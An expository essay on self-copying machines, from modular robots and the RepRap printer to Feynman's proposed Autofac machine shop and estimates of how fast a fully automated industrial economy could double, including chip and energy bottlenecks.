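To copy a seal, an operator steers it towards five spare modules scattered on the floor, using commands for a forward step, a left turn and a right turn. Each module attaches by its magnets. When all five are on, they fold up into a second seal while still attached to the first. The two robots then pull apart through a programmed series of opposing movements. The parent keeps all its original modules, unlike the Cornell robot, which lost its top cube and had to replace it.

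The team reports one successful copy of each robot. The operator judged by eye whether the magnets had caught. The new robots could turn on command, but nobody had tested whether they could make further copies. The 2003 robot with the treads worked without an operator, and its copies could make further copies. The newer robots' advantage is that they need no painted lines and their parts can lie about loosely.

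### How much of the copy is in the parts?

Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, proposes a simple ratio for comparing such machines:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole machine ÷ complexity of a supplied part.

If the parts differ, he recommends using the most complicated one. Complexity could mean the number of solid pieces, the energy or number of operations needed to make something, or the length of the shortest program that can make it.

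If a machine's complexity is just the sum of its parts' complexities, a machine with n parts can score at most n, and it reaches n only when all the parts are equally complex. The Cornell robot scores 4 and the seal 5, however one measures the complexity of the cubes or the modules. Even one part that is much more complex than the others, such as one with a microprocessor, lowers the score. For example, if a controller has a complexity of 50 and three other subsystems have 10 each, the whole machine has a complexity of 80 and its degree of self-replication is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6.

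Chirikjian scores the robots built so far at "tens or hundreds". Robots with four to six modules can score that high only if the measure also counts connections and the way parts work together. He argues that it should, because gears assembled into a transmission can do something that loose gears cannot. He suggests that a bacterium might score in the millions, counting amino acids and other small molecules as the parts. That looks low, since a common gut bacterium contains a few million protein molecules, each typically a chain of hundreds of amino acids.

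The ratio leaves out how neatly the parts are laid out, for which Chirikjian uses entropy, a measure of disorder. If a part can lie in several ways with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A cube in a feeding station can lie in only one way, so its entropy is zero. A part that is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places, facing any of 8 directions, has an entropy of log₂ 8,000, or about 13 bits. The robot has to remove that uncertainty by sensing the part or guiding it mechanically. If a part works equally well when turned end to end, as the seal's modules do, the robot has half as many cases to distinguish and the entropy falls by one bit.

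In 2005, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let small robotic blocks drift at random on a shaking air table, where a correctly linked chain of blocks could form a copy of itself. The blocks could be less orderly because each had sensors to identify its neighbours, but the sensors made them more complicated.

### Is it trivial?

Chirikjian objected to the Cornell robot on these grounds when it appeared. He told Weiss that it assembled complex parts in a trivial way, and that assembling simple parts into something more complex would be more impressive. The cubes contained factory-made motors, chips and magnets that people had already put together, so the robot only had to stack the cubes.

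Defenders of such machines can reply that every replicator depends on its inputs, as Freitas and Merkle told the purists. Animals need food, and a microbe that causes a pneumonia-like disease thrives in the nose but cannot survive in most other places. Chirikjian also accepts this argument and holds that robots and organisms differ only in degree.

The Cornell group's *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) similarly argues that self-replication is a matter of degree. Zykov explained in 2007 that a machine should score lower if its copies are imperfect, if it needs a special environment or outside help, or if it is very simple. On such a scale, an animal ranks far above a two-part robot.

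A robot can replicate without solving a hard problem, as the fuse robot does. The Cornell robot receives its "muscles" and "nerves" already working, whereas a rabbit makes its own from grass. Every module is in effect a vitamin, a part the robot needs but cannot make, and a thousand new seals would need 5,000 modules.

The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel proposed a way to close the gap gradually. He would start with a few complex parts in an orderly workspace. Once the machine can copy itself, he would halve the complexity of each part, double the number of parts and try again, while also making the workspace less orderly. Starting from four modules, 18 such steps would lead to about a million parts, which is the NASA team's guess for its lunar seed. Some steps would be harder than others. Splitting a module into a motor, a chip and a frame gives the robot more assembly to do, but if the motor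 is split too, the robot also has to wind coils and fit bearings.

In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) simulates six kinds of small machine that sort blocks, copy a coded tape and build structures from it. The machines are all built from five basic types of block, including some that expand on a schedule and some that glue their neighbours together. The blocks are far simpler than a robot module, but the model has no gravity, friction or rotation, and glued blocks never break apart. Nobody has made physical blocks that behave this way.

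Most modular robots are not designed to make their own modules. Of the many early proposals that Freitas and Merkle reviewed, only one, by Forrest Bishop, had the machine assemble its own modules from more primitive parts.

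## Printers and machine shops that make their own parts

Modular robots can assemble copies of themselves, but they can't make their own modules. 3D printers and machine shops can make many of their own parts, but the parts still have to be assembled. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer project, relied on people to do this. The Autofac, a machine shop that Carl Feynman proposed in 2024, would use a robot.

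### A printer that prints its own brackets

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer and mathematician at the University of Bath, began RepRap in 2004. The name is short for "replicating rapid prototyper", and "rapid prototyping" is an older term for 3D printing. The machine melts a plastic filament, squeezes it through a nozzle half a millimetre wide and builds an object in thin layers.

Bowyer wanted a machine that reproduced with people's help. Jones, Haufe and colleagues, in *RepRap*, point out that nearly every living species depends on others, and they take red clover as their model. Bees pollinate the clover and get nectar in return. RepRap would make an accurate kit of parts, and people would assemble it, since their hands are far more dexterous than any machine's. In return, the printer would make them useful goods. The first owner to sell a complete set of printed parts to other builders asked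 for a case of beer in exchange.

The team chose printing over milling because a milling machine needs a massive base to withstand cutting forces and vibration, and every copy would need one too. Milling also requires the tool's path to be planned in elaborate detail, whereas printing only requires slicing a design into flat layers and filling in each one. The team ruled out printing methods that use lasers or inkjet heads because the machine probably couldn't make either.

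A commercial 3D printer made the plastic parts for the first production model, Darwin, in 2007. Darwin then printed all the plastic parts for a second machine except one belt tensioner. Vik Olliver, a member of the team, assembled the parts by hand, according to The Engineer's *Machine copies itself*. The second machine worked as well as the first, and on 29 May 2008 it printed its own tensioner in about 20 minutes.

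Darwin made 48% of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers, according to Sells (2009), *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, a doctoral thesis that Bowyer supervised. These fasteners were 73% of all the parts, so including them cuts the share to 0.48 × 0.27, or 13%. Leaving them out is defensible because a builder could glue the machine together instead, though it would then be harder to repair. The tally also treats a motor and a plastic bracket as one part each. The printed share can be measured by weight instead. The second model, Mendel, weighed 7 kg and contained about 1.1 litres of printed plastic, which would weigh at most 1.4 kg, or 20% of the machine.

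The rest of Darwin was steel rods, screws, toothed belts, a wooden build plate, motors and electronics. Apart from the motors and electronics, nearly all of it came from ordinary hardware shops. The team used brass for the nozzle in the printer's hot end, because a nozzle that melts plastic can't be made of the same plastic.

Sells expected the self-made share to reach 67% after some redesign and 94% with three new tool heads, for resin, a conductive alloy and flexible plastic. Motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics would still come from outside. According to the RepRap website, the self-made share is 70%, and the project plans to add circuitry, though not chips.

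The number of machines grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500, by the team's estimate, two and a half years later, doubling every three months. The estimate includes laser-cut machines that companies sold as kits, so it doesn't show how well the printers were replicating.

Factory-made printers eventually prevailed over self-copied ones. Hardly any owners print another printer, according to Hackaday's *Getting It Right By Getting It Wrong* (2016), and a mass-produced one costs less than a home-made copy. Assembly also put people off. *History of desktop 3D printing* (2026), on Darwin's Theories Blog, recounts how its writer ordered parts for an early RepRap, could not get all of them, found the assembly daunting and gave up. He now uses printers from Prusa, a company whose founder began as a RepRap contributor and which still uses many printed parts in its machines.

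Bowyer told Prusa that he considers RepRap finished, now that it is "out in the world". People have made hundreds of versions of its printer, and many commercial models draw on its work. Some hobbyists still build printers largely from printed parts. Beckendorf (2026) writes in *3D Printing A Miniature CoreXY Printer* that this is less common than it was at RepRap's height but easier than ever.

### A machine shop in a cubic metre

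A shop that cuts metal can make the rods, screws and bearings that RepRap builders had to buy. Von Neumann remarked that a machine shop could in principle copy any machine, given enough time and raw materials. In 1980 William Bradley, a consultant at NASA, investigated whether a shop could copy itself. Freitas and Merkle reproduce much of his report. Bradley's test was to list every part of every machine in the shop. If the shop can make them all, skilled operators can use it to build a second shop.

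Bradley concluded that this was possible, and hobbyists have built lathes, drill presses and milling machines from simpler tools. Once people had copied a whole shop, he wanted to replace the people with mobile, computer-controlled manipulators. The shop would also make most of the manipulators' parts, but the chips would come from outside.

Carl Feynman, an engineer who had worked on robots and supercomputers, proposed a much smaller version in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). His Autofac is a 50 kg metal shed about a metre on each side. It has an electricity supply and a wireless link to a data centre, where most of its software runs. The tools inside are about a fifth of the usual size.

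| Job | Equipment |
|---|---|
| Cutting | Three-axis milling machine, two-axis lathe, rotary axis for gears, tool grinder |
| Forming | Sheet-rolling machine, wire-drawing machine, thread roller, arbor press (a lever press worked by the robot) |
| Bearings and motors | Ball-grinding attachment, motor winder |
| Hardening | Heat-treating oven |
| Handling and assembly | Two-armed mobile robot 30 cm tall, precision hand tools |

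To make a copy, the Autofac takes in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other supplies. It builds an empty shed against one of its own doors and fills the shed with tools over the following weeks. It also produces a can of metal scrap and used lubricant. When not copying itself, it would earn money by making metal parts to order.

Feynman estimates that the inputs are 92% steel (about 55 kg of a 60 kg package), 6% lubricant and cutting fluid (3.6 kg), and 2% everything else (1.2 kg). The last 2% includes copper wire, clay for the oven, grinding wheels, abrasive powder, insulation, paint and all the electronics. He got these proportions by scaling down the consumption of the whole American economy, so they are only a rough guide to this machine's needs. The 1.2 kg looks tight, since it has to cover the cameras, the controllers and the copper for every motor.

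### Five weeks per copy

Feynman estimates the copying time as follows:

1 machinist-year ÷ 5 (small size) ÷ 4 (continuous work) × 2 (clumsiness) = 0.1 year, or about five weeks.

Feynman derived his machinist-year estimate from the prices of the machines in a full-size shop. He subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages. This method overstates the labour because prices also cover transport, marketing and profit. But it could also understate the labour, because machine-tool factories work in batches with specialized equipment, while an Autofac makes a few of each part with general tools. Feynman added some special machines to his list for this reason and conceded that he might have missed others. He also asked a professional machinist, who agreed with the estimate, though Feynman called this weak evidence.

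A machinist works about 2,000 hours a year. If a full-size shop contained 5,000 parts, one machinist copying it in a year would have 24 minutes to make and fit each part. That seems fast for one-off work, although the castings arrive close to their final shape.

Dividing by 5 relies on the rule that a smaller machine moving at the same speed finishes each stroke sooner. The rule works for cutting metal. If each cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, the tool removes metal at 1/25 of the rate, but the part has only 1/125 of the volume, so the job takes a fifth of the time. Feynman notes that motors and ovens don't shrink as well as the other equipment. Fits are also a problem, because a gap of 10 micrometres between a shaft and its bearing shrinks to 2 micrometres, while dust and metal chips may be as large as before. Making a part smaller also doesn't reduce the time the AI needs to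 look at it and decide what to do.

Dividing by 4 is reasonable if the machine rarely stops. A week has 168 hours, or 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so the estimate leaves about 5% of the time for breakdowns and waiting.

The factor of 2 for clumsiness is a guess, and the growth rate depends heavily on it. At five weeks per copy, one Autofac would become about a thousand in a year. If the robot took ten times as long as a machinist instead of twice as long, a copy would take 26 weeks, and one Autofac would become four in a year.

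Feynman used the same arithmetic to justify making the machine so small. He compared it with a full-size robotic shop that weighs 6,250 kg and takes 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years, the full-size shops would total about 100 tonnes and the Autofacs 50,000 tonnes. He considered an even smaller machine but thought it would require watchmakers' techniques.

### The missing machinist

Feynman argues that a machine shop could always have copied itself with enough steel, time and a machinist, and that AI can now take the machinist's place. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, would control a robot. Ordinary software would do the arithmetic, keep track of thousands of tasks and calculate the movements of the cutting tools. The model would use the robot to clamp parts, notice when something goes wrong and change the plan. It would learn from metalworking books,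 videos of machinists at work, and people who operate the robot remotely while describing their thinking.

Much of this knowledge has never been written down. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), too much of a machine shop's workflow, including workarounds for the quirks of particular machines, "still has to fit inside somebody's head".

Clamping is a good example. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025), who had machined prototype parts for rocket engines, asked several AI models to plan the machining of a simple brass part. The part was more than ten times as long as it was wide, so it would tend to bend away from the tool or vibrate against it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually missed this. It also tended to propose clamping the part by the end that needed a hole, then turning the clamp 90 degrees to drill it, although the clamp would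 still cover the spot.

Karvonen's own solution would be to start with a bar four times as thick as the finished part and cut it to its final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut bar supports the part as it is cut. This contradicts the usual textbook advice, and machinists learn such methods from each other.

These models date from early 2025, and later ones plan better. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy asked newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, to plan how to make two parts on a lathe. Each plan had to pass 30 to 50 checks. The models sometimes produced a workable plan for the easier part but never for the harder one. A single mistake usually ruins a plan. For example, if the operator forgets to reset the position readout after a cut, every later dimension is wrong. A model that gets each of 40 independent steps right 98% of the time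 produces a correct plan only about 45% of the time.

Software can catch some of these mistakes before any metal is cut. In *MillBill* (2026), a language model chooses the operations, tools and cutting parameters. Geometry software then generates the tool paths, simulates the cut and measures how far the result deviates from the design. This division of labour is close to the one Feynman proposed, and planning may well be the easier half of the machinist's job.

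The physical half includes many small interruptions. One participant in the online discussion of Feynman's proposal had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining. Its robotic cells often ran for six hours or more unattended, but people still had to deal with several problems:

- **Tool wear.** Once or twice a shift, an operator replaced the worn cutting edges and then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size.
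- **Measurement.** Dirt on a part could cause a false reading. The machine was then adjusted to correct an error that didn't exist, which spoiled one or two parts.
- **Chips.** Stringy metal shavings could tangle as often as every 15 minutes. Others got under a part and knocked it out of line.

The cells were still more productive than manual operators, and the company made a lot of money. A factory can easily afford an operator who visits each machine a few times a day, but this doesn't work for a growing population of replicators. If each Autofac needed ten minutes of help a day, a thousand would need about 21 people working full time, and a million would need about 21,000.

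Feynman replied that a pair of robot arms could do all the operators' routine jobs. An Autofac would send any problem it couldn't solve to a person, and every other Autofac would receive the answer. The plan works only if the number of such problems per machine falls faster than the number of machines grows, which Feynman called "a hope and only a hope".

The robot would also need considerable manual skill. Anthropic reports that AI models are improving at robotics, but unevenly. When the models control a robot arm's movements directly, they produce some useful behaviour but rarely complete the whole task.

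Practice is expensive because a tool that hits a clamp can wreck the machine. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning the trade. An Autofac has only one milling machine, and if it breaks, the parts to repair it might have to be made on that same machine. Bradley's shop would make and install its own spare parts, which suggests that an Autofac should make a few spares before it starts to copy itself.

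### Keeping precision from one generation to the next

Even a skilled machinist has to stop errors from accumulating. Suppose that a lathe has an error e, that its copy inherits a fraction k of this error, and that the copying process adds a new error s. The error of the copy is then

e′ = k × e + s.

Growing from one Autofac to a billion takes 30 doublings, so some of the machines would be 30 generations removed from the first. In this example, the first lathe has an error of 0.010 mm, and s, the new error added in each generation, is 0.008 mm. If the copies inherit the whole error (k = 1) and the new errors all point the same way, the lathe is out by 0.25 mm after 30 generations, far too much for a good bearing. If k is 0.2, the error stays at 0.010 mm indefinitely, because 0.2 × 0.010 + 0.008 = 0.010. For any k between 0 and 1, the error settles at s ÷ (1 − k).

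Machinists have several ways to make a part more accurate than the tool that made it. The classic example is the surface plate, a very flat slab used as a reference for measurements. Weinhoffer (2017), in *The Whitworth Three Plates Method*, explains step by step how to make one without a flat surface to copy.

Two plates are not enough, because a plate with a bulge fits perfectly against a plate with a matching hollow. The machinist therefore makes three, compares them in pairs and removes the high spots until every pair fits. Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges on the three plates, with a hollow counting as negative. The three fits require

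a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0.

The first two equations give a = c, and the third then makes all three values zero. A twist can remain in the plates after these comparisons, so the machinist also compares them after rotating one plate 90 degrees.

A lathe can also make parts more accurate than its own. Normally the spindle carries the part, so any wobble in the spindle's bearings makes the part less round. If the part turns between two fixed points at its ends instead, the wobble has little effect. A lathe also uses a long screw to move its cutting tool. If the nut on that screw grips 100 threads at once, it averages their random errors, reducing them about tenfold, so the lathe can cut a new screw with more even threads than its own.

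A participant in the discussion asked Feynman whether an Autofac could make a 1/32-inch drill bit accurate to a ten-thousandth of an inch. Feynman answered that machinists learned to make precise tools from less precise ones between 1750 and 1840, and that an Autofac could apply their methods a little in each generation. The robot could finish parts by lapping, which means rubbing them with fine abrasive, and check flatness by pressing a part against a surface plate and looking for light underneath. Feynman had forgotten to list abrasive powder among the imports and added it after this exchange.

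These methods produce flat and round surfaces, but they don't set the length of a millimetre. A family of Autofacs could gradually come to make every part slightly too large. The parts would still fit each other but not imported components. To prevent this, each machine needs a length standard, either imported or carefully copied from its parent's.

Jones and colleagues dealt with precision more simply in RepRap, by giving the printer adjusting screws so that a builder could adjust a copy to be as accurate as its parent. The builder measured the settings with callipers, which the printer could not make.

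### Two per cent of the mass

Critics of the Autofac object mainly to its "vitamins", the parts it has to import. In the discussion of Feynman's proposal, one critic argued that most of the effort goes into the 2% of the mass that is neither steel nor lubricant. He suggested measuring imports by sale value or by the number of people needed to produce them, instead of by weight.

These measures can diverge widely. Adam Turaj's Studprint, a hobbyist 3D printer, is 92% LEGO, including the screws that move its axes, according to August (2026) in *A LEGO 3D Printer*. Tom's Hardware's *Open-source 3D printer uses $30 of classic LEGO bricks* reports that the bricks cost $30 of the roughly $180 total, or about 17%. Studprint doesn't make its own bricks, but a machine that did would have the same gap between closure by share of the build and closure by cost.

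Feynman agreed that the vitamins are worth far more per kilogram than the steel, but replied that an Autofac only has to produce more value than it consumes. Once it does, he cared most about how fast it can copy itself. He also hoped that mass production would make the "starter pack" of imported parts much cheaper.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because closure by value can change even if the machine stays the same. Suppose a starter pack costs $1,000 and a machine shop would charge $9,000 for the steel parts. An Autofac that makes the steel parts itself has 90% closure by value. Now suppose Autofacs become common and push the price of those parts down to $500, roughly the cost of the steel and electricity. Closure by value falls to 500 ÷ 1,500, or 33%. The critic made a similar point when he predicted that billions of Autofacs would be worth much less than a quick estimate suggests,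 because they would all be good at the same easy job.

Other participants doubted that the imports would stay at 2%. Modern shops cut steel with carbide, which an Autofac can't make. Feynman would go back to hardened steel tools, which the machine can soften, sharpen and harden again. But the steel that machinists prefer for this contains uncommon metals and is hard to heat-treat. The oven needs special wire for its heating elements, and the wire-drawing machine needs dies that are hard to make on a lathe and milling machine. Factories stamp out the thin steel plates for motor cores by the thousand. The Autofac can roll the sheet, but cutting every plate on its small milling machine would take a very long time.

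Feynman thought that about six alloys and four sizes of screw would be enough. Simplifying this way shortens the list of imports, but it usually makes the machine slower or less durable, and a slower machine loses the advantage Feynman cared about most.

A large population also needs an enormous number of starter packs. Feynman imagined putting a single Autofac on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and having a billion of them three years later. They would build windmills and steel mills, so only the starter packs would have to come from outside. Half of the billion packs would have to arrive during the last five weeks. Phone makers worldwide produce about 115 million smartphones in that time, so the plan would need more than four times as many sets of electronics.

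## An automated industrial economy as a self-copying machine

A population of Autofacs could stop importing electronics only if it made its own chips, and chipmaking takes far more equipment than fits in a metal shed. Today, world industry as a whole is probably the only system of machines that makes all of its own parts. Its mines, mills and factories can build more mines, mills and factories from ore, air, water and energy. The United States alone, which Freitas and Merkle used as their example, probably doesn't qualify, because it buys most of its advanced chips from Taiwan and the machines that print the finest circuits from the Netherlands.

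People are parts of this replicator too. They drive its trucks, adjust its machine tools and notice when a batch of steel looks wrong. They also take longer to copy than any other part, since a skilled worker needs about twenty years of upbringing and training. This is one reason the world economy takes decades to double.

### Where a chip comes from

Making a modern chip takes thousands of steps, with precision close to the size of an atom, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023). Chip plants take several years to build. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024.

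Some of the steps use light to print the circuit pattern on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which air and glass absorb, so the printing machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Winston (2026) explains in *ASML* that the light bounces about eleven times, and each mirror reflects at most 70% of the light that hits it. This means at most about 2% of the light reaches the silicon (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02).

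The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and it delivered 48 of them in 2025. According to its *Strategic report* for that year, ASML has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and about 80% of its bill of materials comes from those suppliers.

ASML has only one qualified supplier for each of the hardest parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and coats each with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high. Winston reports that a standard mirror takes months to make and the larger ones for the newest machines take about a year. ASML also depends heavily on the German laser maker Trumpf, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

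The silicon has a supply chain of its own. It starts as quartz, which refiners purify until only about one atom in a billion is foreign. Other companies grow the silicon into single crystals and slice them into discs. Chip plants also need very pure gases and light-sensitive coatings. A few firms, many of them Japanese, supply most of the discs and coatings. Bown and Wang (2024) describe how fragmented the industry has become. Often one company even designs a chip and another makes it.

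Advanced chips are made with EUV machines, which themselves contain many chips, as do the machines that make their parts. A replicator that made advanced chips would therefore need this whole supply chain. One EUV machine weighs about 180 tons, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, well over the 100 tonnes that the NASA team allowed for its entire lunar seed. A self-copying industry could use simpler chips, which don't need EUV light, but its computers would be bulkier and use more power.

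### The fastest possible growth

Besides his self-copying constructor, von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. The calculation starts from a material balance. Industry uses up part of its output as inputs, such as the steel in a car. It uses another part to replace worn-out equipment and a third to build new equipment. People consume the rest. Growth is fastest when they consume nothing, so that

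output = inputs used up + wear replaced + new capital.

Take an economy with a single all-purpose product. Each unit of output uses up a units as inputs and d units to replace wear, and producing one unit a year requires a capital stock of k units. If everything grows at a rate g, new capital takes g × k of each unit of output. The balance becomes 1 = a + d + gk, which gives

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k.

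An economy with two products shows why the mix of industries matters. Suppose that it has only steel and general-purpose machines:

- A machine that makes steel produces 10 tonnes a year, and each tonne uses up 0.2 tonnes of earlier steel.
- A machine that builds machines produces two a year, and each takes 4 tonnes of steel.
- One machine in ten wears out every year.

If an economy has 1,000 machines, split evenly between making steel and building machines, the 500 steelmaking machines produce 5,000 tonnes a year, of which steelmaking itself uses 1,000. The remaining 4,000 tonnes is exactly enough for the 1,000 new machines that the other 500 can build each year. Of these, 100 replace worn-out machines and 900 are additions, so the economy grows at 90% a year. If new machines start work at once, the number of machines doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.77 years, or about nine months.

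If 800 machines made steel and only 200 built machines, the economy would have plenty of steel but produce only 400 new machines a year. Of these, 100 would replace worn-out machines, so the economy would grow by 30% a year. Its owners could speed up growth by assigning new machines to machine-building until the split was even again.

For many sectors, the same balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where x lists the yearly output of every sector. The tables A, D and K give the inputs used up, the wear replaced and the equipment in place for each unit of each product. The von Neumann growth rate is the g that satisfies this equation with every output positive, and x is then the mix of industries that achieves it.

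### Binder's calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, filled in these tables with American data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The US government records what each industry buys from every other, and its 2017 tables divide the economy into 398 sectors. Binder combined them with official figures on equipment, buildings, wear and working hours.

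The calculation assumes that robots and AI do all the work, that every product is otherwise made as American industry made it in 2017, and that the economy doesn't trade. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it replaces about four people. Replacing any worker, physical or not, also takes a share of a data centre to do their thinking. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and does the thinking of about 130 workers.

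The table gives the resulting doubling times in months, converted from Binder's growth rates. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it and adds one more.

| | 2017 working hours | Around the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining needs twice the equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
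| New equipment and buildings arrive late | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots don't need to sleep but cutting tools still wear out and furnaces still need repairs. Such an economy would double every 9 to 14 months if none of its output went to consumption.

Replacing workers with robots and computers adds little to the economy's doubling time, because robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5% in the fastest-growing mix of industries. Heavy industry takes a much larger share, with construction rising from about 5% of output to 20% and machinery from 1% to 17%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with round-the-clock working rises from 11 months to 18.

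That margin may be too small for computing. Binder relies on an estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000, so the tenfold case covers only part of the range. On the other hand, specialized software already does many jobs with far less computing power than a brain-sized model would need.

Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. A factory under construction ties up steel and machines that could otherwise be used to make more machines. In the two-product economy, a six-month delay before each new machine starts work raises the doubling time from nine months to about 13. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. These averages are shorter than the full construction times because builders install some materials near the end. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days,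 but most factories take one to two years.

Mining gets harder as miners use up the best deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's equipment would take roughly as much copper as people have mined so far. Binder estimates that mining each tonne of copper would then take 1.4 times as much equipment, rising to 3.3 times for an economy ten times today's size. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, which matters most for heavy industry, is abundant, so metals alone slow growth very little.

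The last row of the table depends on how much people choose to consume. Binder used a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The planner sets aside a little under half of the growth for people to consume. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a simpler example, in which an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months.

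These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and relatively few machine tools, so its mix is off, as in the two-product economy with too many steelmaking machines. In a separate model of the transition, Binder found that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

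Binder later allowed production methods to change and estimated a doubling time of four to eight months, still without new technology. An automated mine, for example, needs no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts thirty years is also a worse investment than a cheaper one that lasts five. Some older methods become attractive again when labour is nearly free, such as those of a 1940s steel mill, which employed more people but needed less equipment per tonne. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate of American industry has more than halved since 1947 because companies kept buying machines to save labour.

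This estimate is less certain than the first. Binder has to guess how far a builder can cut the weight and cost of each kind of equipment before it fails too often, and old methods may not suit modern products. Removing the offices is the safest of the changes, but has a modest effect by itself.

Both estimates are much longer than the five weeks Feynman expected for an Autofac, which has smaller, faster tools and gets its steel, electricity and chips from outside suppliers.

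### A second estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had already reached a similar figure in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), using two rougher methods. They argue that a single robot probably won't copy itself, but that a set of factories would do so collectively, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

Davidson and Hadshar's first method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added value equal to about half of its physical capital in 2022, so it would take about two years to match the full amount. They expect working day and night to make up for slow construction and the cost of replacing workers, and better management by AI to speed up the process two to four times, which brings the doubling time to a year or less. However, value added excludes the materials that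 manufacturers buy, and the mines and power stations behind those materials, which Binder's tables include, would have to double too.

The second method is to estimate how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. But its price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will make robots for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, most of the factories have to be new, and each robot's price has to cover far more of the factory's cost. Allowing for this and for the cost of building in a hurry, Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year, because AI would do the planning and design that people now do.

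Two groups estimate about a year, but their agreement is only modest support for the figure, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the first method and give the second less weight. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

They expect growth to speed up later, as factories learn to make robots more cheaply. Experience in other industries suggests that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Their upper limit on growth, a doubling time of days or weeks, is based on how fast animals such as fruit flies and rats multiply. This analogy is weak because animals can reproduce without building steel mills and other industrial equipment.

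### Would chips hold it back?

ASML is a good test because it has a strong incentive to expand. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and that this would still not meet demand. At 30% a year, capacity doubles in about two years and eight months. After three years it would be 2.2 times as large, whereas an economy that doubled every year would be eight times as large.

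*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* gives another reason for delay. The steps in chipmaking affect each other in ways that nobody fully understands, so engineers have to run real discs of silicon through a plant and look for defects. An AI can analyse the results quickly, but it still has to wait for the plant to process the discs.

Binder, posting as djbinder, answered the objection in an online discussion. He argued that chip production is a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even if chips turn out to be expensive, so the economy could build far more chip plants and start them earlier. He conceded that one of the larger sectors might contain a hidden bottleneck and that he had not looked into this in detail.

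The answer is right about waiting times. Even if a mirror takes a year to make, a hundred can be made at once with enough polishing machines. In the two-product economy, a one-year delay on every machine raises the doubling time to about 16 months, which is still very fast.

The small share of capital that chips make up is less reassuring. A car without a brake controller is useless even if the controller costs only a few dollars, and so is a robot without a chip. Money can relieve a chip shortage only if someone can use it to make more chips, and making the most advanced ones depends on a few companies with decades of experience. Binder assumes that AI has this experience or can acquire it quickly.

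The data may also understate how much equipment chipmaking needs. The equipment figures are broken down into only about 70 broad industries, and Binder gives each detailed sector the average of its industry. This treats a chip plant like an average electronics factory, although a chip plant needs much more expensive equipment. The model also has no foreign trade, so it in effect assumes that American industry could make EUV machines as easily as it makes similar goods.

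Chips therefore seem the most likely cause of a slow start. They are less of an obstacle over several doublings, because a shortage that large would give companies a strong incentive to copy the suppliers and design robots around simpler chips. A factory robot may also need only a basic chip if an AI in a data centre does most of its computing, though the data centre still needs advanced chips.

### Would energy?

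The case for an energy bottleneck is stronger. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil. Binder estimates that building a second economy of today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels that remain. There isn't enough oil for an economy five times as large. Gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

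An economy without fossil fuels grows more slowly because solar panels, batteries and reactors require more capital than gas plants. At the costs expected for 2030, and with factories working around the clock, Binder's doubling time rises from 11 months to 17 with nuclear power and to 18 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. These figures don't include construction delays, and four hours of batteries won't last through a winter night.

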